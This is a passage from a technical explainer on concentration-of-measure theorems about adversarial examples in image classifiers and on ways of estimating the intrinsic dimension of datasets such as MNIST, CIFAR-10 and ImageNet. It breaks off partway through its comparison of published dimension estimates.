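# The low intrinsic dimension of natural image datasets and what it does to concentration-of-measure bounds on adversarial robustness

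## What do the concentration bounds claim, and where does dimension enter?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 researchers showed that a small, deliberately chosen change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an accurate classifier return a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A classifier is adversarially robust if such changes don't alter its labels. Researchers proposed many defences, but attackers quickly broke most of them.

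From 2018 on, several groups offered a mathematical explanation for why small changes to an input can fool a classifier. In a space with very many dimensions, most of the probability lies near the boundary of any large region, so almost every input is a short step away from one with a different label, or from one that the classifier gets wrong. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. The theorems assume that the data spread widely through a high-dimensional space. Photographs do not, because their pixels depend on one another so strongly that a much smaller number of variables, the intrinsic dimension of the dataset, is enough to describe how the images vary. How well the theorems apply to photographs depends on how this low dimension affects their assumptions.

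### Images as points, changes as distances

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The length of the list is the ambient dimension, D, which is 784 for MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels in grey), 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 150,528 for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes, at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels). Each image is a point in D-dimensional space, and changing the image moves the point.

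Researchers usually measure the size of the move, ε, in one of two ways. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual test on CIFAR-10 allows an l∞ change of 8/255, so each of the 3,072 values may shift by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. If all of them shift that far, the l2 distance is about 1.74. For comparison, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the expected squared distance between two random points in the pixel cube as D/6, which corresponds to a distance of nearly 23 for CIFAR-10.

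Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, say that a point x from class c has an ε-adversarial example if some point within distance ε of x receives a label other than c. Other papers use slightly different definitions, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compare in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The definitions compare the classifier's label for the altered image with its label for the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the altered image. For an accurate classifier and small ε, the three nearly coincide, provided that small changes don't alter the true label. That assumption does not always hold. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that even people level off near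 90% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, because some of the attacks produce pictures that no longer fit their original label.

Ambient dimension, D, is the number of values used to store each image, while intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent ways the images can vary. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes a manifold as a smooth, possibly curved object that looks like flat d-dimensional space near each of its points, as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. One of the paper's datasets contains pictures of a face at 64 by 64 pixels, so D is 4,096. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary. These three numbers determine all 4,096 pixel values, so the pictures lie on a curved three-dimensional surface in 4,096-dimensional space.

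### How a half sphere comes to cover everything

The theorems all rely on the ε-expansion of a set A, which is the set of all points within distance ε of A. If A is the region that a classifier labels as something other than "cat", its ε-expansion consists of A and every "cat" point that an adversary with budget ε can move into A.

How much an expansion adds depends heavily on dimension. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere covers half the surface, and extending it southward by 0.1 (a little under six degrees of latitude) raises that to 55%. On a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same extension covers virtually the whole southern hemisphere. The squared coordinates of a point on this sphere sum to 1, so each coordinate has an average square of 1/3,072 and a typical size of about 0.018, whichever direction is chosen as north. Nearly all points therefore lie within a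 few hundredths of the equator.

A general measure of the effect is the concentration function. Let μ be the probability distribution of the data. For a starting probability α and a distance ε, define

h(μ, α, ε) = the smallest value of μ(ε-expansion of A), over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ α.

Strictly, h is an infimum, since a smallest value may not exist. The older textbook function fixes α at one half and gives the share left uncovered. A distribution is concentrated when h is close to 1 even for small α and small ε. Computing h would require searching every possible set, which is infeasible in general, but for some spaces an isoperimetric inequality can replace this search. The classical example is that the ball has the least surface area of all shapes with a given volume. In Paul Lévy's version for the sphere, no set covering at least half the sphere expands less than a hemisphere does.

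### The sphere theorem

Shafahi and colleagues place the data on the unit sphere in D dimensions. Each class c has a probability density there, and a classifier cuts the sphere into regions, one for each label. Choose a class whose region covers at most half of the sphere, which is true of every class with at most one exception. Then draw a random point of that class. With probability at least

1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(D − 1)ε²/2)

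either the classifier already gets the point wrong or the point has an ε-adversarial example. Distance here means distance along the surface of the sphere.

To prove the bound, let R be the region with label c. Since R covers at most half the sphere, its complement covers at least half. By Lévy's inequality, the ε-expansion of the complement (all points within ε of it) is at least as large as that of a half sphere, which is known to cover at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(D − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere. A point of class c is safe only if it lies outside the complement's expansion, so the safe points cover at most √(π/8) · exp(−(D − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.

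That is a statement about area, but the theorem is about probability, and V_c converts one to the other. It is the class's highest density anywhere on the sphere, divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the whole sphere. V_c is 1 for a class spread evenly over the sphere and 10 for a class spread evenly over a tenth of it. No patch of the sphere can hold more of the class than V_c times the patch's share of the area, so at most V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(D − 1)ε²/2) of the class is safe. Subtracting this from 1 gives the theorem. The argument does not depend on the shape of the boundary or on anything about networks or training.

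Some values from the formula, for spheres with as many dimensions as the three datasets have pixel values:

| D | Share of the sphere that can be safe at ε = 0.1 | ε that endangers 99% of a class with V_c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1.25% | 0.128 |
| 3,072 | about 1 in 7 million | 0.065 |
| 150,528 | about 1 in 10^327 | 0.009 |

The distances in the right-hand column shrink like 1/√D. The sphere has radius 1 whatever the image size, so these distances are best read as fractions of a typical input's length.

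A large enough V_c makes the bound vacuous, meaning that it guarantees only that a probability is at least zero or some negative number. At D = 784 and ε = 0.1, a V_c of 80 is enough. At D = 3,072 it takes a V_c of about 7 million, which corresponds to a class confined to a seven-millionth of the sphere. We can't judge from three-dimensional intuition whether that is a high or low concentration for a class of photographs.

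The choice of norm also matters, more than the formula suggests. A straight line between two points on the sphere is shorter than the path along its surface, and the l∞ distance is never longer than the straight line, so an adversarial example within ε along the surface is also within ε in l2 and l∞. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the theorem holds for all three distances, adding that different values of ε suit different norms. That qualification matters a good deal for l∞, because at D = 3,072 a typical coordinate has size 0.018, and changing every coordinate by up to 0.065 is enough to overwrite the input entirely. They also prove a companion theorem for the cube of pixel values between 0 and 1, which contains actual images.

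The theorem also applies to a classifier that makes no mistakes at all, and this is its most surprising feature. If the labels are perfect and a short step still changes them, then the truth itself changes within a short step. Human judgement is one of the ways to divide the sphere into labelled regions, so the theorem covers it as well. Suppose that people go on seeing a cat under every change of size ε, for most pictures of cats. Then the class of cats cannot satisfy the theorem's conditions with a moderate V_c. (The 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people does not decide the matter, because the attacks in their evaluation targeted a network and not the human viewers.)

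### Starting from the errors

A second kind of theorem starts from the mistakes a classifier makes. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, assume that every possible input has a true label, and they call the set where the classifier disagrees with it the error region. The ordinary error rate is the probability of this region. The adversarial risk at distance ε is the probability of its ε-expansion, since an input within ε of the region is one that an adversary can push into it. The theorem, in the compact notation of Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, is then

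adversarial risk at ε ≥ h(μ, error rate, ε).

Stated this way, the bound follows almost directly from the definitions. The error region has probability equal to the error rate, and h is the smallest probability that any set of that probability can have after expansion. The only difficulty is determining h for the data at hand.

The 2018 paper uses the textbook concentration function, which deals only with sets of probability at least one half, so it needs an extra argument to show that a small error region expands to more than half the probability. Suppose the ε-expansion of the error region had probability at most one half. Its complement, S, would then have probability at least one half, and in a concentrated space the ε-expansion of S would cover nearly everything. If the probability left uncovered were less than the error rate, the expansion of S would have to overlap the error region.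 Some point of S would then lie within ε of an error, which is impossible because S contains only points outside the error region's ε-expansion. So the expansion of the error region covers more than half the probability, and a further expansion of moderate size covers nearly all of it.

On the sphere, the bound is easy to compute because the set that expands least is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond some latitude. At D = 3,072, a cap that holds 1% of the sphere begins only about 0.042 from the equator. If the error region has that size, an adversary who can move inputs that far can bring at least half of them into it, and one who can move them twice as far can reach 99%. A cap that holds one millionth of the sphere begins at about 0.086, so cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold only about doubles the distance.

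Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody show that the same 1/√D behaviour, relative to the size of the space, holds for a broad class of distributions called normal Lévy families. These include the uniform distribution on the sphere, Gaussian distributions with equal spread in all directions, and strings of independent random bits. The result covers more distributions than the sphere theorem but has worse constants. It is also narrower in one respect, because it does not apply to a classifier with no errors, whose error set is empty and so cannot be expanded. The authors left the question of whether photographs form a concentrated space to future work, and the 2019 paper begins by stating that the answer was still unknown.

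### The concentric spheres, and two different claims

This line of theorems began with an artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). The researchers drew random points from two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. In 500 dimensions, a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million new ones without error. The researchers then searched for mistakes by moving along the sphere in small steps, so that the true label could not change. They found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from typical points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

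Gilmer and colleagues explained this with the cap argument. If a classifier is right on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√D, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With an error rate of one in ten million, the formula gives about 0.23 in 500 dimensions. The network's 0.18 was therefore not far from the largest mean distance possible for any set of errors of that size. Networks of quite different designs, trained on different amounts of data, were also near the limit for their error rates. Below 100 dimensions the search found no errors, though this does not prove that none exist.

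These spheres can be classified robustly. A rule that compares the input's length with 1.15 makes no errors, even after any l2 change smaller than 0.15. The sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not forbid such a rule, because it puts all classes on the same sphere. Training can also produce a perfect rule, as a simple network built from squared terms did when Gilmer and colleagues supplied unlimited fresh data. With a million training points, the same design made no errors on 20 million test points, yet its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 directions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a different method that, on the same spheres, yields a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest sample, where standard networks have great trouble.

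"No classifier can be robust" and "the classifiers we train are not robust" are claims that need different evidence. The first is about the data and the way of measuring distance. It covers every possible classifier, including ones that no one knows how to build, so only a theorem about the data distribution can establish it. The error-region theorem supports a weaker form, that no classifier with a given error rate can be robust. The second claim is about existing networks, and anyone can test it by attacking them.

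The evidence for the claim about existing networks is very strong. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard CIFAR-10 network labels 94.78% of test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker may change each value by up to 8/255. Networks trained on adversarial examples do much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench, a public ranking, is 75.28% accurate under attack. Without attack it is 93.6% accurate, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The accuracies under attack are upper limits on robustness, since a better attack might succeed where the standard ones failed.

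We can't tell from any of this whether the missing quarter is achievable, because a fundamental limit and a poor training method would both produce a gap between accuracy and robustness. Gilmer and colleagues did not claim that their theorem holds for real images, and they noted that even if it did, a model that made fewer errors could still be robust.

### Where the D comes from

Dimension enters the sphere theorem through the exponent. A random point on the sphere spreads its length about evenly over D directions, so its component in any one direction is usually small when D is large. Most points therefore lie close to any given equator, and the safe share of the sphere falls off as exp(−(D − 1)ε²/2). This argument depends on data that use all D directions. Real images may instead lie near a structured surface of low dimension, so *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a book on the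 theory of deep learning, treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry and not as a proof that robust image classification is impossible.

Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in one CIFAR-10 class have an intrinsic dimension of about 20, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Is the dimension in the exponent 3,072 or 20? If it is 3,072, how large does V_c become for a class that lies on such a thin sheet?

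## How is the intrinsic dimension of an image dataset estimated?

The figure of about 20 for a CIFAR-10 class is estimated from the distances between images. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2 on a line, by 4 on a flat sheet and by 2^d in d dimensions. If the data fill a d-dimensional surface evenly near a point x, the number of data points within distance r of x grows in proportion to r^d. The number of pixels doesn't affect this growth, because all the data lie on the surface. If 10 images lie within some distance of x and 80 lie within twice that distance, the count has grown by a factor of 8, or 2^3, so d is 3.

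In symbols, if r_k is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour in a sample of n points,

k/n ≈ f(x) · V_d · r_k^d

where f(x) is the density of the data on the surface at x and V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope d, and some early estimators simply fit that line. Another, the correlation dimension, applies the same idea to the share of all pairs of points that are closer together than r.

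The growth law also explains why high dimensions are hard to estimate. In 20 dimensions, halving a ball's radius cuts its volume to about a millionth. A point's neighbours therefore all lie at nearly the same distance from it, and the estimate depends on the small differences between those distances. Adding images helps only slowly, because halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million times as many.

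### Maximum likelihood

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, chose the d that makes the observed neighbour distances most probable. Picture a ball around x whose radius t grows from zero, and record each radius at which it reaches another data point. If the sample is large and the ball small, these radii behave like a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur independently of one another. Let ρ be the expected number of data points per unit of volume near x. The ball then contains ρ · V_d · t^d points on average, and the rate at which new ones appear is the derivative of that count:

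λ(t) = ρ · V_d · d · t^(d−1)

The log-likelihood of neighbours at distances r_1, …, r_k is the sum of log λ(r_j) minus the integral of λ out to the edge of the ball. It has two unknowns, ρ and d. Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero makes the expected number of points in the ball equal to the actual number. Substituting that into the equation for d removes ρ altogether, and leaves

d̂(x) = 1 / [ average of log(r_k / r_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1 ]

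This works because, given r_k, the k − 1 nearer neighbours lie at random in the ball of that radius, and each is within r of x with probability (r/r_k)^d. The average of log(r_k/r_j) is therefore 1/d, and inverting it recovers d.

Suppose that the four nearest neighbours of an image are at distances 8.0, 8.6, 9.0 and 9.3. The three logarithms are log(9.3/8.0) = 0.151, log(9.3/8.6) = 0.078 and log(9.3/9.0) = 0.033. Their average is 0.087, so the estimate is 1/0.087, or about 11.5. The estimate depends only on ratios of distances, so it is the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. If the nearest image had been at 7.0 instead of 8.0, the estimate would have been 7.6.

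An estimate from one image is therefore very noisy. Levina and Bickel show that dividing by k − 2 in the average makes the estimate unbiased, with a variance of about d²/(k − 3). The standard deviation is nearly a quarter of d with 20 neighbours and about d with four. To reduce the noise, they average the local estimates over all the images in the dataset.

Averaging does not remove a bias that every local estimate shares. With the formula above, which divides by k − 1, the expected local estimate is d · (k − 1)/(k − 2), which is twice the true value at k = 3. In 2005 David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani suggested averaging the inverses of the local estimates and inverting only at the end:

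d̂ = 1 / [ average of 1/d̂(x_i) over all points x_i ]

Under the Poisson model, the mean of 1/d̂(x) is exactly 1/d for every k, so the bias disappears. For two images with local estimates of 8 and 24, the plain average is 16 and the corrected one is 12. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used the corrected version to estimate the dimension of common image datasets. For the largest datasets, they computed it at a random subset of images but searched the whole dataset for neighbours, which saves time without changing the expected result.

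The formula assumes that the points are independent draws from one distribution, that the surface is smooth, and that the density is constant within the ball. The last assumption makes choosing k a tradeoff between bias and variance, because a small k gives noisy estimates, while a large k requires a wide ball, in which the density may vary and the surface may bend. In simulations with a five-dimensional Gaussian, Levina and Bickel got estimates that were far too high for the smallest k, close to 5 at k = 10, and too low for large k. The shortfall grew with the dimension and shrank with the sample size. Pope and colleagues, citing MacKay and Ghahramani, say that the bias of the corrected estimator instead goes upwards as k increases. They report results for several values of k between 3 and 20, which shows how much the estimate depends on k.

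The main error in high dimensions is underestimation. Levina and Bickel drew 1,000 points from spheres of up to 30 dimensions and compared their maximum likelihood estimator with the correlation dimension and the straight-line fit. All three underestimated the dimension of the higher-dimensional spheres. The correlation dimension had the smallest bias, but its standard deviation was at least ten times that of maximum likelihood. Levina and Bickel attribute the underestimates to the sample size, because in high dimensions a ball small enough for the density to be constant contains too few points.

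In theory, a large enough sample solves the problem. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's 2025 survey cites a result that, for compact surfaces of bounded curvature, the best possible estimator's worst-case probability of getting the whole number d wrong falls exponentially as the sample grows. The rate depends on unspecified constants, so we can't tell from this result whether 50,000 photographs are enough.

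### Two neighbours, or one point

A smaller ball means less curvature and less variation in density, and the smallest ball that still gives a ratio of distances contains two neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, built an estimator called TwoNN on that ratio, μ = r_2/r_1. If the density is constant out to the second neighbour, the volume of the ball out to the first neighbour and the volume of the shell between the first and the second are independent random quantities with the same exponential distribution. Their ratio is μ^d − 1, and its distribution contains no unknown density. From this they derive the probability that the ratio of distances is at most μ:

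F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

Half of all points should therefore have a ratio above 2^(1/d). This median is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0002 in 3,072. Rearranging the formula gives −log(1 − F) = d · log μ, so d is the slope of a straight line through the origin. To estimate it, one computes μ for every point, sorts the values, uses each value's rank to estimate F, and fits the line.

A few points with a very large μ can distort the fit. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, Facco and colleagues got an estimate of about 6, which rose to about 22 when they dropped the 10% of points with the largest μ. On a uniform 14-dimensional cube, the same step only changed the estimate from 14.09 to 13.91, and they adopted it as standard. Salvatore and colleagues used TwoNN to get the figure of about 20, and they treat TwoNN values as lower bounds unless the number of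 samples is exponential in d.

Using such close neighbours makes the estimate sensitive to noise, which affects small distances most. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat two-dimensional sheet and added slight Gaussian noise in 20 further directions. With all the points, the nearest neighbours were so close that noise accounted for much of the distance between them, and the estimate rose above 2. With random subsets of about 1,000 points, the neighbours were farther apart and the estimate was 2. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation on smaller and smaller subsets and looking for a range over which the estimate stays constant. The dimension of a noisy dataset therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured, which for these estimators is the spacing between neighbouring samples.

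The derivations apply to one point at a time, although d has so far been a single number for the whole dataset. The local intrinsic dimensionality at x is the exponent in the growth law at x as r approaches zero. In practice, we estimate it with the maximum-likelihood estimate d̂(x) before any averaging. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the dimension of the surface that contains x, which is the same number when the data lie smoothly on that surface. The paper allows a dataset to consist of separate surfaces with different dimensions. In the paper's illustration, a handwritten 1 varies only in its slant, while an 8 also varies in its proportions.

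### Adding the angles

The directions of x's neighbours also give information about the dimension. On a line, two neighbours of x lie in the same direction or in opposite directions. In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/d in d dimensions, so a typical angle is about 13 degrees from a right angle in 20 dimensions and about one degree from it in 3,072.

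*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) starts from DANCo, an older method that combines distances and angles. For real samples, distances tend to underestimate the dimension and angles tend to overestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. DANCo also corrects for the sample size by simulation. For each candidate dimension m, it draws as many random points from an m-dimensional ball as the dataset contains and computes the same distance and angle statistics for them. It then selects the m whose statistics best match those of the data. The simulated samples have the same shortage of close neighbours as the real one, so the comparison removes much of the resulting bias.

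Huang and colleagues keep the mismatch in distance and the mismatch in angle as two separate curves, so a user can check whether both give the same dimension. They also replace DANCo's distance statistic, which uses the first neighbour, with the ratio of the distances to two farther neighbours, such as the tenth and the fifth. On 24 artificial surfaces, with noise equal to 40% of the typical spacing between neighbours, this lowered the average error from 27.7% to 17.6%.

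Their other change deals with differences in contrast, which matter especially for photographs. Low-contrast images lie near the average image of a dataset, so they are relatively close to every other image. From any high-contrast image, they all lie in roughly the same direction, which pulls the typical angle between neighbours away from 90 degrees. In a simulated dataset of dimension 70 whose points varied in size in this way, the original matching gave an estimate of 22.8. When the researchers ignored the typical angle and compared only how tightly the angles cluster, the estimate rose to 66.7. Dividing out the known sizes first and then using the original matching gave 71.9, which confirms that the variation in size had caused the error. An estimate for photographs may therefore depend on whether their contrast has been normalised.

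### Counting directions of variance

An older approach is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_D of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of pixel values varies together. If the data lie on a flat d-dimensional sheet, exactly d eigenvalues are nonzero. With real data, few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so one estimates d by counting the eigenvalues above a chosen threshold.

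The participation ratio avoids the threshold:

PR = (λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²)

The participation ratio of the covariance eigenvalues equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and D, the number of dimensions of the data space, if the variance is the same in every direction. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2.

Both counts can differ widely from the number of degrees of freedom, because a curved surface can extend into many more directions than it has dimensions. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a "spaghetti line", the curve whose hundred coordinates are sin(t), sin(2t), …, sin(100t). Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because t alone fixes the position on the curve, but a PCA-based estimator gave 98. If t is uniform over a full turn,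 the hundred coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the participation ratio is exactly 100. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux use a less extreme test surface, a deformed sphere of dimension d that occupies 2d linear dimensions and bends in all of them.

The participation ratio can also greatly undercount degrees of freedom. Take a flat 20-dimensional sheet on which the data have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 19. Locating a point takes 20 numbers, but the participation ratio is only 1.4 because it gives little weight to directions with a small variance. Salvatore and colleagues find a participation ratio of about 10 for a CIFAR-10 class, half their TwoNN value. The two results are compatible because the participation ratio depends on how the total variance divides among straight directions, while TwoNN depends on how neighbours fill the space around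 a point.

Local PCA reduces the effect of curvature by applying PCA only to the nearest neighbours of a point, where a smooth surface is almost flat. The neighbourhood must be small enough to be nearly flat but contain more than d neighbours, since k neighbours cannot span more than k directions. Levina and Bickel caution that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of neighbourhood and threshold, and consider PCA better suited to exploring data than to estimating their dimension.

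### Reading the dimension from a diffusion model

Since 2022 researchers have also estimated dimension with diffusion models, the neural networks behind many image generators. Developers add Gaussian noise of various strengths σ to the training images and train the network to remove it. The trained network provides an approximation to the score, a vector that gives the direction in which the probability density of noisy images rises fastest. At a noisy image y, the score is

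s(y) = (average of the clean images that could have produced y − y) / σ²

If the noise is slight, the clean images that could have produced y all lie close to the point on the data surface nearest to y. The score at y therefore points toward the surface, at a right angle to it. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that this holds more and more exactly as the noise shrinks to zero.

A d-dimensional surface has D − d independent directions at right angles to it, so counting the independent directions of the scores gives D − d. To estimate the dimension at an image, Stanczuk and colleagues make 4D slightly noisy copies of it, compute the score at each, and put the resulting vectors into a matrix. A singular value decomposition then measures how far the vectors extend in each independent direction. D − d of the singular values should be large and the other d close to zero, and the method separates the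 two groups at the largest drop. It gave 11 and 51 for spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space, and 1 for the spaghetti line. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) instead uses the largest ratio between successive singular values, because the length of the score vectors fluctuates with the noise level.

The method can fail if the network has learned the score inaccurately, or if the noise is so strong that the surface bends noticeably within the cloud of noisy copies. It is also slow, because a single CIFAR-10 image requires 12,288 score vectors. Kamkari and colleagues needed two and a half hours to compute the vectors for one image in Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, even though that model compresses each image to 16,384 values.

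They proposed a much faster estimator, FLIPD, which starts from the way noise dilutes density. Noise of strength σ spreads a d-dimensional sheet of data over a thickness of about σ in each of the D − d missing directions. The density at a point on the sheet is then proportional to σ^(d − D), and a plot of its logarithm against log σ has slope d − D. An earlier method, LIDL, trained a separate generative model at each of several noise levels and fitted this slope. Kamkari and colleagues get it from a single diffusion model with the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as noise spreads it out. In the simplest case the result is

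FLIPD(x) = D + σ² · (div s(x) + ‖s(x)‖²)

where div s, the divergence, adds up how fast each component of the score changes along its own pixel. On a flat sheet with evenly spread data, the score is zero at x and falls at a rate of 1/σ² in each of the D − d missing directions. The bracket is then −(D − d)/σ², and the formula gives d.

FLIPD resembles counting neighbours. Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026) show in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* that, if one computes the score exactly from a finite set of images instead of using a network, FLIPD is a weighted average of the squared distances from x to the images, divided by σ². Each image's weight is proportional to exp(−distance²/2σ²). Gaussian noise of strength σ in d dimensions has an average squared length of dσ², so dividing by σ² gives d.

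The choice of σ sets the scale at which dimension is measured, as the size of the neighbourhood does for the older estimators. Kamkari and colleagues tested FLIPD on a "string within a doughnut", a circle running through the inside of a hollow ring-shaped surface. For points on the surface, FLIPD gave 2 at low noise. At high noise it gave 1, because at a large enough scale the surface looks like a circle too. The learned score becomes unstable at the very lowest noise levels, so Kamkari and colleagues take the value at a bend in the curve of FLIPD against noise level.

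Kamkari and colleagues proved that FLIPD tends to the true dimension, but only for flat surfaces. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the proof to smooth curved surfaces and to collections of surfaces separated by gaps. These results assume that the score function is known exactly. When a neural network estimates it, Kamkari and colleagues found that FLIPD on images depends strongly on the network's architecture, which they list as a limitation.

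A diffusion model's training loss can also be used to estimate intrinsic dimension. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) considers a network that predicts the noise in a noisy image. The network can recover the part of the noise that points off the data surface, because clean images have no such component. It can't recover the part along the surface, because moving an image along the surface produces another plausible image. In units of the noise variance σ², each of the d directions along the surface adds 1 to the expected squared error and the other directions add nothing, so a perfect network has a loss of d, the intrinsic dimension.

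Real data may not lie exactly on a surface. If they have a thickness τ in the missing directions, Yeats and colleagues prove that the loss is at least

d + (D − d) · τ²/(σ² + τ²)

For d = 20 and D = 3,072, a thickness of a tenth of σ raises the estimate to 50. In tests on five artificial surfaces, the loss gave somewhat more accurate estimates than FLIPD on average, but accuracy again depended on the network. On a 32-dimensional surface in 128 dimensions, at the same noise level, the estimate was off by about 4 with a transformer and about 29 with a simpler network.

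Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, identifies a reason such estimators go wrong when D is much larger than d. FLIPD gets a small number by subtracting a sum of D − d large terms from D. For a CIFAR-10 class with d = 20, a 1% error in all those terms shifts the answer by about 30. Osada's method instead counts the directions that lie along the surface. The rates at which the score falls along each direction are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the negative log-density, which are close to zero along the surface and close to 1/σ² off it. A smooth filter maps the small eigenvalues to nearly 1 and the large ones to nearly 0, and the estimate is their sum after filtering. A 1% error in a large eigenvalue then makes almost no difference to the estimate.

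Osada tested this on artificial data in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. On a mixture of nonlinearly embedded surfaces with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions, the average error was about 5. FLIPD was off by 1,241, and the method of Stanczuk and colleagues was off by 2,986 because it assigned almost every point nearly the full 3,072 dimensions. FLIPD did slightly better than Osada's method on one simpler 900-dimensional dataset. The filter works only if there is a clear gap between small and large eigenvalues, so Osada recommends plotting them to check that the cut-off falls in the gap.

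All of these models still need data. Seo and colleagues prove that for a smooth d-dimensional surface, the ideal FLIPD value at noise level σ differs from d by at most order σ². They also prove that, for a wide range of noise levels, no estimator of that value from n images alone, with or without a neural network, can have a worst-case squared error smaller than order 1/(nσ^d). Here nσ^d is roughly the number of images within distance σ of a given one. At d = 20, halving σ cuts the first bound to a quarter and multiplies the second by about a million.

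## What dimensions have been found for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and can they be trusted?

Published estimates for these datasets are all far below the number of pixel values, but they vary widely. With the corrected maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), Pope and colleagues got 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet as the number of neighbours, k, went from 3 to 20. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, applied MLE, TwoNN and local PCA to MNIST and CIFAR-10. Estimates from diffusion models are much larger. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 66 for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, using the score-vector method of Stanczuk and colleagues.

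| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE, k = 3 to 20 | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues |
| MLE, k = 5 | 13 | 28 | – | Haldar and colleagues |
| TwoNN | 15 | 32 | – | Haldar and colleagues |
| TwoNN | 15 | 11 | – | Pope and colleagues |
| Local PCA | 38 | 9 | – | Haldar and colleagues |
| GeoMLE | 25 | 96 | – | Pope and colleagues |
| Neighbour-graph distances | 7 | 7 | – | Pope and colleagues |
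| TwoNN, single classes | – | 21–23 | – | Salvatore and colleagues |
| TwoNN, single classes | 12–15 | 26 | 31–36 | Huang and colleagues |
| Distances and angles, single classes | 14–20 | 16–34 | 21–59 | Huang and colleagues |
| Eight methods, digit 1 only | 8–85 | – | – | Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux |
| Diffusion model, single digits | 66–152 | – | – | Stanczuk and colleagues |

GeoMLE is a version of MLE that compares neighbourhoods of different sizes to correct for curvature and uneven density. The neighbour-graph method measures distance along chains of neighbouring images instead of straight through pixel space.

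### Disagreements between methods

In Pope and colleagues' MLE results, the estimated dimension rises mostly between k = 3 and k = 5 and is almost the same at k = 10 and k = 20. MNIST has the lowest estimate and ImageNet the highest at every k, which fits the intuition that digits vary in fewer ways than photographs.

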